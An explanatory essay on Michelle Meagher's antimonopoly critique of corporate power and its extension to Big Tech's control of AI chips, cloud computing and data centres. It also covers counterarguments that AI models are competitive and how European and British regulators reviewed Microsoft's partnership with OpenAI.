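# Michelle Meagher's antimonopoly case against Big Tech control of AI

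## Michelle Meagher and her theory of corporate power

Michelle Meagher is a London competition lawyer, the author of *Competition is Killing Us* (2020) and a co-founder of the Balanced Economy Project, which campaigns against concentrated corporate power. Competition law, which Americans call antitrust, covers mergers, cartels and the abuse of market power. Meagher belongs to the antimonopoly movement, whose members hold that concentrated private power is itself a political and economic harm, and that the law should disperse it. The movement often targets Big Tech, meaning Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. These firms also control much of the computing power behind artificial intelligence, so campaigners have extended the argument to AI. Meagher supplies a general theory of corporate power, while most of the detailed claims about AI come from other people.

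### From competition lawyer to campaigner

Meagher says she was a Thatcherite as a teenager and believed in free markets. She studied economics and then law, and worked at the law firms Linklaters and Allen & Overy, at two regulators (Britain's Office of Fair Trading and the US Federal Trade Commission), and at the World Bank's International Finance Corporation. She says she changed her mind in 2013. In *In Conversation with Michelle Meagher*, an interview with the Washington research group Equitable Growth, she explained that she came to think that unrestricted competition could do harm, and that the large industry of lawyers, economists and officials around competition law was failing to keep markets competitive.

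She left legal practice that year and spent the next five years among specialists in corporate governance, the rules on who controls companies and for whose benefit. Much of her theory comes from combining that field with competition law. Competition lawyers tend to assume that competition between firms has good results, and they seldom look at what motivates the people running those firms. Meagher is now a Senior Policy Fellow at University College London's Centre for Law, Economics and Society and a Senior Fellow at SOMO, a Dutch centre for research on multinational corporations. According to SOMO's page *Michelle Meagher*, she researches the systemic sources of corporate power there.

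The Balanced Economy Project grew out of a long article by the journalist Nicholas Shaxson, which called for an antimonopoly movement outside the United States. The Tax Justice Network, which campaigns against tax havens, published it in November 2019. Barry Lynn, an American journalist prominent in the US antimonopoly movement, sent the article to Meagher in late 2020. She, Shaxson and John Christensen, the main founder of the Tax Justice Network, started working together almost at once. In March 2021 they launched the project's newsletter, *The Counterbalance*, with seed money from the Joffe Charitable Trust, a British charity.

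By then they had interviewed more than 60 people, including trade unionists, small-business owners and competition lawyers. They wanted competition policy to focus less on consumer prices and efficiency and more on power, resilience and democracy. They also wanted to bring unions, small firms and civil society into meetings with regulators, who mostly met companies. They thought Europeans were complacent, and cited the European Commission's approval in December 2020 of Google's purchase of Fitbit and its store of personal data.

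The founders of the Balanced Economy Project deliberately use "monopoly" loosely. They apply it to any firm with excessive economic or market power, rather than only to the sole seller in a market. They do this because, under the narrower dictionary definition, Amazon's lobbyists can always point to Amazon's competitors. The wider meaning also covers power over workers, suppliers and citizens. But somebody has to decide how much power is excessive, and the definition provides no test for that.

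### The argument of *Competition is Killing Us*

Meagher (2020), in *Competition is Killing Us*, starts from the collapse of a garment factory in Dhaka in 2013, which killed more than 1,000 workers. She builds the book around six beliefs that she thinks false, which Equitable Growth's *Myths about competition in the global economy harm humanity and our planet* (2021) lists as follows:

- Free markets are competitive.
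- Companies compete by trying to respond best to society's needs.
- Corporate power is benign.
- Antitrust law and regulation already control corporate power.
- The law requires companies to maximise financial value for shareholders.
- We are all shareholders, so we all benefit when companies serve shareholders.

Meagher disputes the first belief by citing rising concentration in three quarters of US industries over the past 25 years. That figure alone doesn't prove much, since a market can become concentrated because one firm makes a better product. She answers that incumbents stay dominant by buying or copying challengers rather than by making better products, and that venture capitalists become reluctant to fund anyone who might have to compete with a giant.

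The second belief connects her two fields. Directors who run a company for its shareholders, a doctrine known as shareholder primacy, can raise profits by making something better or cheaper. They can also do it by acquiring enough market power to escape competition, or by pushing costs onto other people, as a factory does when it pollutes a river. Economists call such costs negative externalities. Competition can strengthen the incentive to push costs onto others, because a firm that pays for safe buildings may lose orders to one that doesn't. The same market can therefore have both too little competition and too much, which Meagher calls a paradox. She resolves it by describing the problem in terms of power instead of competition. In *A Systems Approach to Antitrust Reform* (Meagher, 2021), a draft essay based on a talk to Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), she says the underlying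 problem in both cases is the power to shut out rivals and to exploit people who depend on the firm.

She argues that directors have more freedom to look beyond shareholders' interests than they admit. She points to section 172 of the UK Companies Act 2006, which requires directors to consider employees, suppliers and the environment. Her reading is generous, because the main duty in that section is to promote the company's success for the benefit of its members, its shareholders. The sixth belief is easier to attack, because share ownership is at least as unequal as income, so profits made at the public's expense go mostly to the wealthy.

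Meagher (2019), in *Powerless Antitrust*, gives a historical explanation for why competition law doesn't catch any of this. In nineteenth-century America, state legislatures chartered corporations for particular purposes and often limited their size, their lines of business or their holdings in other companies. State attorneys general could ask a court to dissolve a corporation that exceeded its charter. Standard Oil, facing such an order in Ohio, reincorporated in New Jersey. Congress passed the Sherman Act, the first federal antitrust law, in 1890, but after 1911 the courts read it as a ban on unreasonable conduct, which left corporate power itself mostly unrestricted.

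Between the 1950s and the 1970s, the jurist Robert Bork and other scholars associated with the University of Chicago narrowed the question again. They promoted the consumer welfare standard, which judges business conduct mainly by its effect on consumers, especially through price, output and quality. In Meagher's account, this reversed the old suspicion of corporations, because a dominant firm now looked either efficient, and so deserving of its position, or only temporarily dominant.

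In the Pitchfork Economics podcast *Author interview competition is killing us with Michelle Meagher*, Meagher gives examples of what a price test misses. Uber's rides were cheap partly because venture capital subsidised them and partly because drivers went without sick pay, a cost borne by the rest of society. Facebook charges its users nothing, so a price test has almost nothing to measure. Yet advertisers pass their costs on to shoppers, and, citing CMA research, she likens this to a £500 tax on every British household, most of it going to Google and Facebook.

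Meagher wants regulators to approve fewer mergers, treat promised savings with suspicion and break up companies whose size is the problem. Merged firms should have to prove afterwards that the promised benefits reached consumers, or risk having the deal undone. Where a company will stay large whatever regulators do, she would change who controls it by putting drivers on Uber's board and musicians on Spotify's, and by giving such groups a legal right to enforce directors' duties towards them. She also argues that small players should be free to organise. Because Uber calls its drivers independent businesses, the law treats their collective bargaining as an illegal cartel, while two large firms that want to coordinate can merge. She would revive dissolution for companies that repeatedly damage the public interest, using powers that already exist in British insolvency law and American state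 law.

### One merger under two tests

A hypothetical merger shows where her approach differs from the consumer welfare standard. Suppose the only two hospital groups in a region want to merge. They expect to save $10 million a year by closing a duplicate laboratory and another $20 million by holding down nurses' pay, since a nurse who wanted a different employer would have to move away. Of this $30 million, they will use $12 million to cut charges to patients and insurers and keep the other $18 million. The quality of care stays the same.

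| Who | Change per year | Strict consumer welfare test | Meagher's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients and insurers | +$12 million | Decides the case | Evidence of a public benefit |
| Nurses | −$20 million | Outside the test | Exploitation, and a sign of power |
| Hospital owners | +$18 million | Outside the test | A reason to ask who the savings are for |

A regulator using the strict test clears the merger, because buyers pay less for the same care. Meagher would ask who benefits from the efficiencies and who pays for them. Two thirds of the saving is a transfer from nurses' wages, and only the laboratory saves real resources. She would put the burden of proof on the hospitals and hear from the nurses before deciding. If the merger went ahead, she would want the nurses to have a say in running the merged group and the regulator to check later whether charges had fallen.

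The example is more favorable to the merger than the evidence suggests. Equitable Growth cites research which found that hospital mergers neither reduced costs nor improved care, and that dominant hospital groups held down the pay of nurses and physicians. If charges rise, the merger fails both tests. An economist might add that hospitals which push wages down usually end up with fewer nurses, and that the resulting decline in care would count against the merger even under the consumer test. The two approaches therefore conflict only in a narrower set of cases, where consumers gain and others are harmed.

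### The case for consumer welfare

*Powerless Antitrust* appeared in a 2019 issue of the CPI Antitrust Chronicle devoted to this dispute. The same issue included an article by James Bernard, Rebecca Kirk Fair and D. Daniel Sokol on why the standard works and one by Marina Lao on strengthening enforcement within it.

The best defence of the consumer test begins with the hospital table. The test gives an answer that a court can check and a company can predict. Meagher's test doesn't specify how to weigh a dollar lost by a nurse against a dollar saved by a patient, and an official who may weigh everything can justify nearly any decision, including a favour to a well-connected firm. Defenders add that blocking a good merger loses real savings, whereas high prices should attract new competitors in time. ITIF (2026), an American technology think tank, similarly argues that big is sometimes good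 and that interventionist antitrust defeats itself. Noah Phillips, then a commissioner at the Federal Trade Commission, accepted that better wages and a cleaner environment were worthy aims but denied that competition policy was the way to achieve them.

Meagher has a good reply to Phillips. Labour and environmental law work only on companies that cannot bend them, and a firm with enough money and political access can get rules weakened or treat fines as a running cost. If so, somebody has to deal with that power first, and legislators wrote antitrust law to do this. To the charge that her approach would politicise enforcement, Meagher answers that enforcement is already political, since big business gets nearly all the say, and that the politics would be better in the open. She also separates tests from goals, so price effects would remain part of the evidence on whether a merger serves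 the public interest. She leaves the definition of the public interest to public debate and legislation, which won't reassure a judge who must soon rule on a merger.

Her evidence is less decisive than she makes it sound. She points to studies in which prices rose after mergers, even in moderately concentrated industries, and says the consumer welfare standard has failed by its own measure. But the standard is supposed to stop mergers that raise prices, so someone who wants tougher enforcement within that framework could conclude from the same studies that regulators have applied a sound test badly. Meagher has to answer that the standard inherently leads to bad application, and she does have some evidence for this. The merging companies hold the information and write the forecasts of savings, and regulators do not systematically check those forecasts afterward. When the European Commission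 created a chief economist's office in 2003 to strengthen its cases, defendants hired their own economists, who reached opposite conclusions that the courts found about as convincing.

### Bigness and outright bans

If companies can win any argument about effects, one option is to stop arguing about effects. Meagher moved in this direction in a March 2025 article for ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication. She was responding to Donald Trump's return to the White House and the departure of Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter, who had led US antitrust enforcement under President Biden. Both belonged to the Neo-Brandeisian movement, named after Louis Brandeis, the Supreme Court justice who thought large corporations were a danger to democracy. Critics were declaring the movement over, but Meagher urged its members to finish developing its ideas and to archive them publicly before they disappeared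 behind paywalls.

Meagher divides the limits on corporations into extrinsic ones, which govern what a company may do, and intrinsic ones, which govern its size, lifespan and number of lines of business. Most antitrust, tax and environmental law sets extrinsic limits. She thinks these have become close to meaningless for the biggest firms, and cites a report that the technology giants could pay off all their fines from 2024 in under three weeks. Early general incorporation laws set intrinsic limits, such as a lifespan of 20 years for companies in Pennsylvania and 40 in Ohio. Such limits have mostly disappeared because states competed to offer companies the loosest terms, and Meagher wants reformers to reconsider them.

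Meagher finds her own side timid about bigness. Khan and Kanter sued large companies but seldom attacked size as such. The European Union's Digital Markets Act does use size as a trigger, placing fixed duties on the largest digital platforms. But it makes break-ups a last resort, which Meagher calls a major missed opportunity.

Per se rules ban conduct without requiring proof of its effects in each case. Courts already apply one to price-fixing, although Meagher points out that the authorities still have to discover the cartel. The other rules she mentions include Robert Lande and Sandeep Vaheesan's proposal to ban all big mergers and the legal scholar Zephyr Teachout's idea that companies above a certain size should lose limited liability, which keeps shareholders from having to pay a company's debts. Meagher also proposes that authorities bring cartel cases only against dominant firms.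 Many competition lawyers would find this startling, but it fits her view that weak parties should be free to band together.

The legal scholar Crane (2024) describes the wider movement similarly in *The Radical Challenge to the Antitrust Order*, writing that its members want to replace the commitment to competition with a norm against domination, bring back bright-line prohibitions and give economists a smaller role. Meagher adopts much of this position in an undated interview, Schöpflin Stiftung's *Drei Antworten von Michelle Meagher*. She says that open-ended investigations, even investigations into "power", will inevitably fail, and that size limits, structural limits and outright bans must replace them. This is hard to reconcile with her 2021 essay, where she asked regulators to develop better tools for assessing power.

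Bright lines address the complaint that nobody could administer her approach. Under a size limit, a regulator would stop the hospital merger without calculating anyone's gains or losses. But the region would lose the $10 million that closing the laboratory would really have saved, and lawmakers would have to choose the limit. In *Powerless Antitrust*, Meagher borrows thresholds from others, such as the $1 billion in revenue above which Senator Elizabeth Warren would require a federal charter, but does not settle on a maximum size of her own.

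### What she has said about AI

Meagher has said very little about AI under her own name. No article, talk or interview by her devoted to AI between 2023 and 2026 has come to light, and the ProMarket article does not discuss it. In July 2024, well into the AI boom, Gaudot and Meagher (2024) considered in *Harnessing Economic Competition for a Sustainable Europe* whether competition policy could help the EU meet its environmental targets. She has also discussed the Google monopoly cases on the technology podcast Computer Says Maybe, in *A $20bn Search Engine w/ Michelle Meagher*.

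The nearest thing to a personal statement from Meagher is *Beyond Big Tech*, a People vs Big Tech manifesto that she signed as an individual alongside more than 70 organisations. The signatories ask governments to break up dominant technology firms, block more mergers and require interoperability, so that rival services can work together. They also want public money for digital infrastructure built on open-source software. These demands could all apply to AI companies, but the manifesto has nothing specific about AI.

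Meagher also appears in the acknowledgements of three other publications. *Beyond Big Tech* (2024), the white paper that accompanies the manifesto, thanks her among some two dozen experts for "valuable contributions". Joe Westby drafted it with significant input from Claire Godfrey of the Balanced Economy Project, and it includes a section on public-interest AI and a complaint that Big Tech's narrow interests are shaping AI innovation. *Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025), the AI Now Institute's report on the AI industry, names her among about fifty people who contributed and gave feedback. *Breaking Up the Giants of Harm* (Shaxson and Godfrey, 2024), the Balanced Economy Project's report on break-ups, also thanks her, and Shaxson and Godfrey say that all errors are their own. Godfrey is the organisation's executive director, and its website lists Meagher as a co-founder,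 with no staff or board post. The detailed arguments about chips, data centres and AI models therefore belong to the organisations and the people who signed the publications, and the acknowledgements do not show which of those arguments Meagher would defend.

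## AI data centres and control of the AI stack

The AI stack consists of the layers that go into making and selling AI: chips, data centres and cloud computing, data, models, and the products that reach users. In *Licensed to Loot* (2026), the Balanced Economy Project argues that a handful of companies control this stack, and that they and their financiers created a data centre boom whose costs fall on the public. People who think AI is competitive usually point to models, where new developers keep appearing and prices keep falling, so the two sides are often discussing different layers.

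### Who leads each layer

Nvidia designs most of the graphics processing units (GPUs) used to train and run AI models, but it owns no factories. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the chips, using machines from the Dutch company ASML that print circuits onto silicon. Cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) install the chips in data centres and rent the computing power to developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

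| Layer | Leaders | Share | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design software | Cadence, Synopsys, Arm | Over 60% together | 2025 |
| Machines for printing the latest chips | ASML | Sole supplier | 2025 |
| Contract chip manufacturing | TSMC | Over 60%; about 90% for the most advanced chips | 2024 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix | Over 50% | 2025 |
| GPUs for AI | Nvidia | Over 80% | 2025 |
| Cloud infrastructure | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | About 26%, just under 20% and about 16% | Third quarter of 2026 |
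| Models | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others | No reliable figure | 2026 |
| Consumer products | OpenAI's ChatGPT | No reliable figure; over 900 million users | Early 2026 |

The chip figures come from the OECD's 2025 survey, *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure*. Nvidia's lead depends partly on CUDA, the software developers use to program its chips, which makes switching to another supplier expensive. Nvidia's gross margin is over 70%. AMD, its closest rival, has signed a supply deal with OpenAI, while Google and Amazon design their own chips. In China, where American export controls restrict Nvidia's sales, Huawei had an estimated 28% of the market in 2025, against Nvidia's 54%.

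Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) gave Amazon 29%, Microsoft 20% and Google 13% of world spending on cloud computing in the third quarter of 2025. A year later, Amazon had lost three points, Google had gained three and Microsoft had slipped, as Haranas (2026) reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3*. Together the three companies hold just over 60%, about the same as in 2023, although quarterly spending has grown from $68 billion to $168 billion. Other estimates of their combined share are higher. CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (2026) put it at 67% a quarter earlier, and the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) quotes 74% for 2023. Analysts evidently disagree about what counts as cloud computing, but in all of these estimates the three companies receive most of the spending.

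### How power in one layer reaches the next

The most common link between layers is a deal in which a cloud company invests billions in an AI developer, and the developer agrees to train and run its models in that company's data centres. The investment then comes back to the cloud company as sales. In November 2024, for example, Amazon invested another $4 billion in Anthropic, which named Amazon Web Services its primary training partner.

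If a cloud company invests $4 billion in an AI developer and the developer spends $3 billion of it on the investor's computing services, the investor has spent a net $1 billion plus the cost of running the machines. It also owns a stake in the developer and can report $3 billion of sales. A rival cloud company could offer cheaper computing and still lose the contract, because it would also have to replace the investment. Microsoft's much larger deal with OpenAI started in a similar way.

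Chip companies also invest in their own customers. In September 2025 Nvidia committed to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI for new data centres, and OpenAI committed to buy millions of Nvidia's GPUs for them. Takshashila Institution's *The AI Investment Cycle* (2026) treats this as circular financing, in which a company funds its customers and the money returns as sales that look like independent demand. Nvidia has also invested in CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI, and until 2032 it must buy any computing capacity that CoreWeave fails to sell.

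A dominant company can also use exclusive contracts, bundling or rebates. A cloud company with its own AI model might sell the two together on terms an independent developer could not match. A chip supplier might serve its largest customers first during a shortage. Rebates are harder to spot because they look like low prices.

Suppose a data centre operator needs 100 chips at $100 each, and must buy at least 70 from the dominant supplier because some of its software runs only on that supplier's chips. The supplier offers 10% off the whole order if the operator buys all 100 from it, which brings the bill to $9,000. If the operator buys only 70, it pays the supplier $7,000, so it saves money only if a rival sells it the other 30 for less than $2,000. The rival must therefore charge less than about $67 a chip, a third below the list price, to beat a 10% discount.

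The European Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion in 2009 over rebates to computer makers. The EU's highest court ended the case in Intel's favour in 2024, stressing that regulators must analyse the economics thoroughly and answer the defendant's arguments. The case's failure 15 years after the fine is good evidence for Meagher's complaint that companies can outlast any inquiry into the effects of their conduct.

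Most of these dangers in AI infrastructure remain legally unproven. When the OECD reviewed the field in 2025, several authorities were investigating chip designers, but none had completed an enforcement action directly about AI infrastructure. Regulators had been more successful in challenging mergers. Nvidia abandoned its $40 billion purchase of Arm in 2022, after authorities in Britain, the United States and the EU raised concerns that Nvidia could restrict rivals' access to Arm's chip designs.

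### The argument of *Licensed to Loot*

The Balanced Economy Project published *Licensed to Loot* under its own name. The launch announcement credits no individual author and does not mention Meagher. Claire Godfrey spoke for the paper, and the organisation has since presented it to two British MPs.

The organisation calls the boom "a manufactured investment cycle" in the paper's introduction, which the legal research blog beSpacific reposted. It argues that consumers did not ask for the data centres and that nobody has made a credible case that the whole economy will benefit. Technology companies and financiers, it says, built them for speculative profit and then persuaded governments that AI was inevitable. The organisation made a similar argument about finance and climate policy in an earlier report, *Too Big to Cool*. The new paper focuses on Britain and the EU.

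It accuses Nvidia, TSMC, Amazon, Microsoft and Google of locking up the supply chain through partnerships such as Microsoft's with OpenAI and Amazon's with Anthropic. It gives asset managers nearly as much attention. In a follow-up article, *Big Finance and Big Tech are Looting the AI Boom*, the organisation points out that Blackstone disclosed over $70 billion of data centre assets in 2024, with another $100 billion in prospect. BlackRock has set up a partnership with Microsoft and Nvidia that aims to raise up to $100 billion. Much of the money these firms manage belongs to pension savers and sovereign wealth funds, so the public may bear part of the loss if the boom collapses.

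These are large sums, but the technology companies spend more, so the asset managers look more like important partners in the boom than joint leaders of it. According to the OECD, the five largest US technology firms made $400 billion of capital investments in 2025, and forecasters expect $660 billion in 2026. Blackstone's holdings, built up over years, come to less than a fifth of what the five firms spent in 2025 alone.

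It is also hard to show that anyone manufactured the demand. Spending on cloud infrastructure rose by 57% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, which suggests that customers want a lot of computing. But some of those customers are AI developers spending money that chip and cloud companies gave them, and the sales figures don't separate this spending from the rest. The claim that there is no credible case for wider benefits goes too far. The OECD reports that economists widely expect AI to raise productivity, although their estimates of the gain vary a lot.

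*The AI investment race*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, offers another possible explanation for overinvestment. It models the boom as a race in which the winner takes most of the market. Each company invests more than is best for society because it hopes to capture revenue that would otherwise go to a rival. Debt and circular stakes then make a crash more damaging. This supports the Balanced Economy Project's warning about financial risk, but in the model the companies overspend because they are competing. That explanation is closer to Meagher's own idea that a market can have too little and too much competition at the same time.

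### The electricity figures and the three-year claim

The Balanced Economy Project says that power demand from British data centres will rise from 1.5 gigawatts to more than 8 by 2030, and that requests for grid connections jumped from 41 to 125 gigawatts in seven months. The requests are about 15 times the demand the organisation expects in 2030, so developers will probably never build most of these projects. The announcement also leaves unclear whether all the requests came from data centres. Speculative projects in the queue may still delay factories and housing. The organisation says that full local grids have temporarily halted housing developments in London.

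The organisation says data centres used 22% of Ireland's electricity in 2024 and expects them to use more than all households combined by 2027. Ireland is unusual in being a small country with many large data centres, so it is a poor guide to what most of Europe should expect. But it shows how far the build-out can go when a government welcomes it.

The organisation's figure for British cloud computing comes from the CMA, which found in 2025 that AWS and Microsoft each had between 30% and 40% of spending. Microsoft's share is therefore well above its share worldwide, and Britain depends more heavily on these two suppliers than the world as a whole does.

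The boldest claim is that data centre hardware becomes obsolete in three years. The OECD's evidence partly supports it. New AI chips typically come out every one or two years, Nvidia has committed to annual releases, and a new chip can quickly make the previous one redundant. The economist Servaas Storm, who expects the AI boom to fail, warns that specialised chips and servers could become economically obsolete within two or three years.

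A chip becomes economically obsolete when a newer one does the same work more cheaply. The old chip still runs, and its owner can earn money from it as long as customers will pay more than its electricity and upkeep cost. Older chips may suit inference (running a finished model), which is less complex than training. Buildings, cooling systems and grid connections outlast several generations of chips, so a landlord faces less risk than the company that owns the chips. The three-year figure is a reasonable warning for investors in AI chips, but it understates the useful life of a data centre as a whole.

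### A moratorium and other demands

The Balanced Economy Project wants governments to:

- force disclosure of who owns and finances data centres, and on what terms;
- stop relying on single suppliers in public procurement;
- attach competition principles to AI industrial policy, so that public money does not strengthen dominant firms;
- break up concentrated ownership of AI infrastructure;
- pause approvals of new large data centres until regulation has caught up.

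Disclosure would be a small burden, and without it nobody can tell how much of the demand is circular. The procurement proposal is also practical, because before signing a contract a government can insist that its software run on more than one company's cloud. The call for a break-up is much vaguer, because the organisation does not say in its announcements which assets each company would have to sell.

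The moratorium on new data centres has the most political support but also the most awkward side effect, since a policy against concentration might protect the incumbents. Amazon, Microsoft and Google already have enormous data centres. A ban on new ones would make existing capacity scarcer and more valuable, and could stop smaller cloud companies from building enough to compete. To avoid this, the Balanced Economy Project could propose exempting smaller providers, or approving projects that open their computers to rivals on fair terms. The moratorium also needs a clearer end point than the moment when governance has caught up.

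In *Stop Dirty Data Centres* (2026), Godfrey answers that she does not oppose digital infrastructure, and that a pause is meant to stop the current boom from entrenching power. She wants governments to find out who owns the data centres and who benefits from them before committing land and electricity. This is a good argument for delaying projects that need public subsidies or scarce grid capacity, but a weaker one for stopping every large project, including one that supplies its own electricity and introduces a new competitor.

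Some politicians have moved towards her position. Edinburgh's councillors voted 51 to 10 to seek a moratorium, and Denmark has put data centres at the back of the queue for grid connections. The British government, by contrast, announced a Data Centre Covenant in November 2026, under which a "ministerial control centre" will speed up planning and power for strategic projects. In return, developers must show that they help with electricity bills, local investment, environmental standards, jobs and national security, as Alexander (2026) reported in *'Completely lacking in teeth'*. None of these five tests deals with competition or ownership, which are the Balanced Economy Project's main concerns.

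### The case that AI is competitive

Goldstein and Salib's *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Minnesota Law Review, 2026) argues in detail against the antimonopoly view. A natural monopoly exists when one firm can supply a whole market more cheaply than two. The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman had argued that AI models might fit this description, because training a model is very expensive while answering one more question costs almost nothing. A popular model would also collect more data from its users, improve, and attract more users.

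Goldstein and Salib reply that training costs are small compared with the market. They estimate that a leading model might cost $1 billion to train, while OpenAI spends perhaps $5 billion on answering users and expected over $13 billion in revenue in 2025. A second developer therefore duplicates only a modest part of the total cost. Later developers can also catch up cheaply. OpenAI's GPT-4 cost about $100 million to train, and in late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a better model for just over $5 million. Critics noted that this sum excludes DeepSeek's research costs, but anyone can now copy the method. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that training costs halve every eight months, which would cut a $100 million bill to $12.5 million in two years.

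Goldstein and Salib also doubt that user data gives the leading companies a lasting advantage. Developers now improve their models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever produced correct answers. Good problems matter more for this kind of training than having many users. They conclude that governments should leave the model market alone for now, because the prospect of temporary profits encourages companies to innovate.

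The OECD's data largely support their view of models. Its quality-adjusted price index for language models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. The number of developers working on such models for reasoning, coding and similar tasks rose from 9 to 47. The number of developers with the best model at a given price rose from two to eight in three years, and a model usually holds that position for only a few months. Customers' bills may still rise, because AI agents use far more computing per task than chatbots do.

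But Goldstein and Salib explicitly leave chips and cloud computing out of their analysis. In a footnote they accept that these markets look "somewhat concentrated", and substantially more so than the market for models. They also set aside what happens when one company operates in several layers of the AI stack, which is central to the Balanced Economy Project's complaint. The OECD finds strong competition among models and serious structural risks in chips and cloud, and the two findings are compatible.

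Falling model prices are weak evidence of competition in AI infrastructure. Better methods and pressure from rivals can lead developers to cut prices while Nvidia keeps its margin on the chips that nearly all of them need. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, free customers from dependence on any one developer, but customers still have to buy or rent the computers.

The success of OpenAI and Anthropic is better evidence. In 2017 Google had the money, the computing power and the key invention behind modern language models, yet two start-ups overtook it. Both took money from larger companies, but Goldstein and Salib point out that capital always comes from earlier successes and that neither Microsoft nor Amazon owns its partner outright. But the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues in *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* that Big Tech firms can absorb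 losses while AI products come and go, and are best placed to profit eventually. A cloud company with a stake in one developer and contracts with several others can profit whichever of them succeeds.

Competition has begun to reach AI infrastructure. CoreWeave went from almost nothing to more than $1.5 billion of quarterly revenue in two years, according to TechInsights' *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion*. Anthropic and SpaceX entered the world's top ten cloud providers in the third quarter of 2026. Google's own chips are a serious challenge to Nvidia. The Balanced Economy Project therefore overstates its case when it claims that five companies have locked up control of the supply chain. But Google, Nvidia's most powerful challenger, is also one of the five, so a buyer who moves from Nvidia to Google may get a better price without making Big Tech any smaller.

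TSMC has more control over its market than any of the other companies. It said in 2024 that its technology went into 99% of the world's AI accelerators, the chips designed for AI work, including those of companies trying to displace Nvidia. Breaking up TSMC would do little to change this, because its lead depends on factories that cost tens of billions of dollars and take years to build, and splitting them between two owners would not add any. Buyers need a second manufacturer, and Intel has reportedly begun large-scale production of the most advanced chips in the United States after investing $32 billion.

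## Microsoft, OpenAI and the limits of merger control

Merger control lets a competition authority review, and if necessary block, a deal that gives one firm control or influence over another. Microsoft has invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI without buying it, and the German, EU and British authorities each considered whether merger control applied. All three concluded it did not, so none decided whether the deal harmed competition. The Balanced Economy Project and its allies think Big Tech has learned to get what it wants from a takeover while avoiding the review.

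### The deal and the crisis at OpenAI

OpenAI started in 2015 as a non-profit and set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. The fullest public account of its deal with Microsoft is the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), although the authority removed many details at the companies' request. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019, an undisclosed sum in March 2021 and $10 billion in January 2023. The CMA puts the total at $13 billion, which implies about $2 billion in 2021.

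In return, Microsoft received an exclusive licence to most of OpenAI's technology, although OpenAI could still sell products based on it. OpenAI had to run its models on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and buy computing power only from Microsoft. Microsoft got few formal powers because OpenAI's non-profit parent controlled the business. The 2019 and 2021 agreements allowed Microsoft to appoint a director to the parent's board, but it never did, and the 2023 agreements dropped that right.

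On 17 November 2023 the non-profit's board dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Two days later Microsoft announced that it had hired him to run a new research lab. Most of OpenAI's staff then threatened to follow him unless the board reinstated him and resigned, and Microsoft publicly offered jobs to any who wanted them. On 21 November OpenAI announced that Altman would return and that most of the board would change. In December Microsoft gained the right to send a non-voting observer to board meetings.

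### What counts as decisive influence

EU merger rules apply only if a deal causes a lasting change of control and the companies' turnover is high enough. The European Commission's *Commission Consolidated Jurisdictional Notice under Council Regulation (EC) No 139/2004* (2008) defines control as the possibility of exercising decisive influence. The Commission therefore doesn't have to show that an investor has used that influence.

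Global Legal Post's *European Union* explains that decisive influence is the ability to impose or block strategic decisions. A minority investor may have it through a veto over the budget, the business plan or the appointment of senior managers. Strong economic links can also be enough. But Chambers' *Merger Control 2025* (2025) notes that the vetoes investors usually get to protect their money, such as over closing the company, don't normally confer control by themselves. An investor with 30% of a company and a veto over its budget would probably have decisive influence, while one entitled to half the profits might not.

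British and German law can reach weaker links, but each adds other conditions.

| Authority | Link needed | Main other conditions | Finding on Microsoft and OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Decisive influence on a lasting basis | Turnover thresholds | No lasting control (2024) |
| CMA | Material influence, or a move from there to a higher level of control | UK turnover or share of supply, and a four-month time limit | Material influence since 2019, but no move to control (2025) |
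| Bundeskartellamt (Germany) | Material competitive influence | Value of the deal and substantial activity in Germany | Influence since 2019 or 2021, but no duty to notify (2023) |

### The submission of January 2024

In the Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *Submission to European Commission on Microsoft-OpenAI “partnership” merger inquiry* (30 January 2024), ten organisations argued that Microsoft had decisive influence over OpenAI. The signatories included the Balanced Economy Project and SOMO, where Meagher is a senior fellow, but the document does not name her.

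The signatories first pointed to Microsoft's reported $13 billion investment in OpenAI, which would reportedly give it 49% of OpenAI's profits once early investors had been repaid. Microsoft could answer that its returns were capped and that its votes covered little beyond ordinary investor protections. The CMA later found internal documents in which Microsoft used its position as the largest funder to exert considerable influence over OpenAI's commercial policy. But in October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from investors including Thrive Capital, SoftBank and Nvidia, which made it less dependent on Microsoft.

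The exclusive cloud arrangement is better evidence of control. The signatories pointed out that Microsoft could stop rival cloud companies from doing business with OpenAI. An AI developer cannot train or sell a model without computing power, so its only supplier may be able to block its plans without a vote. Microsoft told the CMA that supplying computing power had not given it control, and OpenAI insisted that it alone decided which models to build. Both claims could be true even if Microsoft limited what OpenAI did with the models. The CMA found that Microsoft's hold over computing had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its products and to work with some companies that used other clouds.

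The signatories also worried about Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology and confidential plans, especially through its observer on OpenAI's board. They suspected a "reverse killer acquisition", in which an investor stops developing its own product because it can use the other company's, and asked whether this was why Microsoft had dropped its assistant Cortana in 2023. But an observer has no vote, and Microsoft gave up the seat in July 2024. Microsoft also continued to develop its own models. In August 2023, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Enterprise, which Microsoft told the CMA was aimed directly at Microsoft's business customers.

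The signatories relied most on the events of November 2023. They argued that Microsoft had forced the board to back down and that it "ultimately pulls the strings" at OpenAI. The CMA, which had access to the companies' internal documents, described Microsoft as an influential actor rather than the driver of events. The board had not consulted Microsoft about dismissing Altman and gave it less than an hour's notice. Altman, his executives and the staff who signed the petition all pressured the board, and Microsoft's views on the new directors were not decisive.

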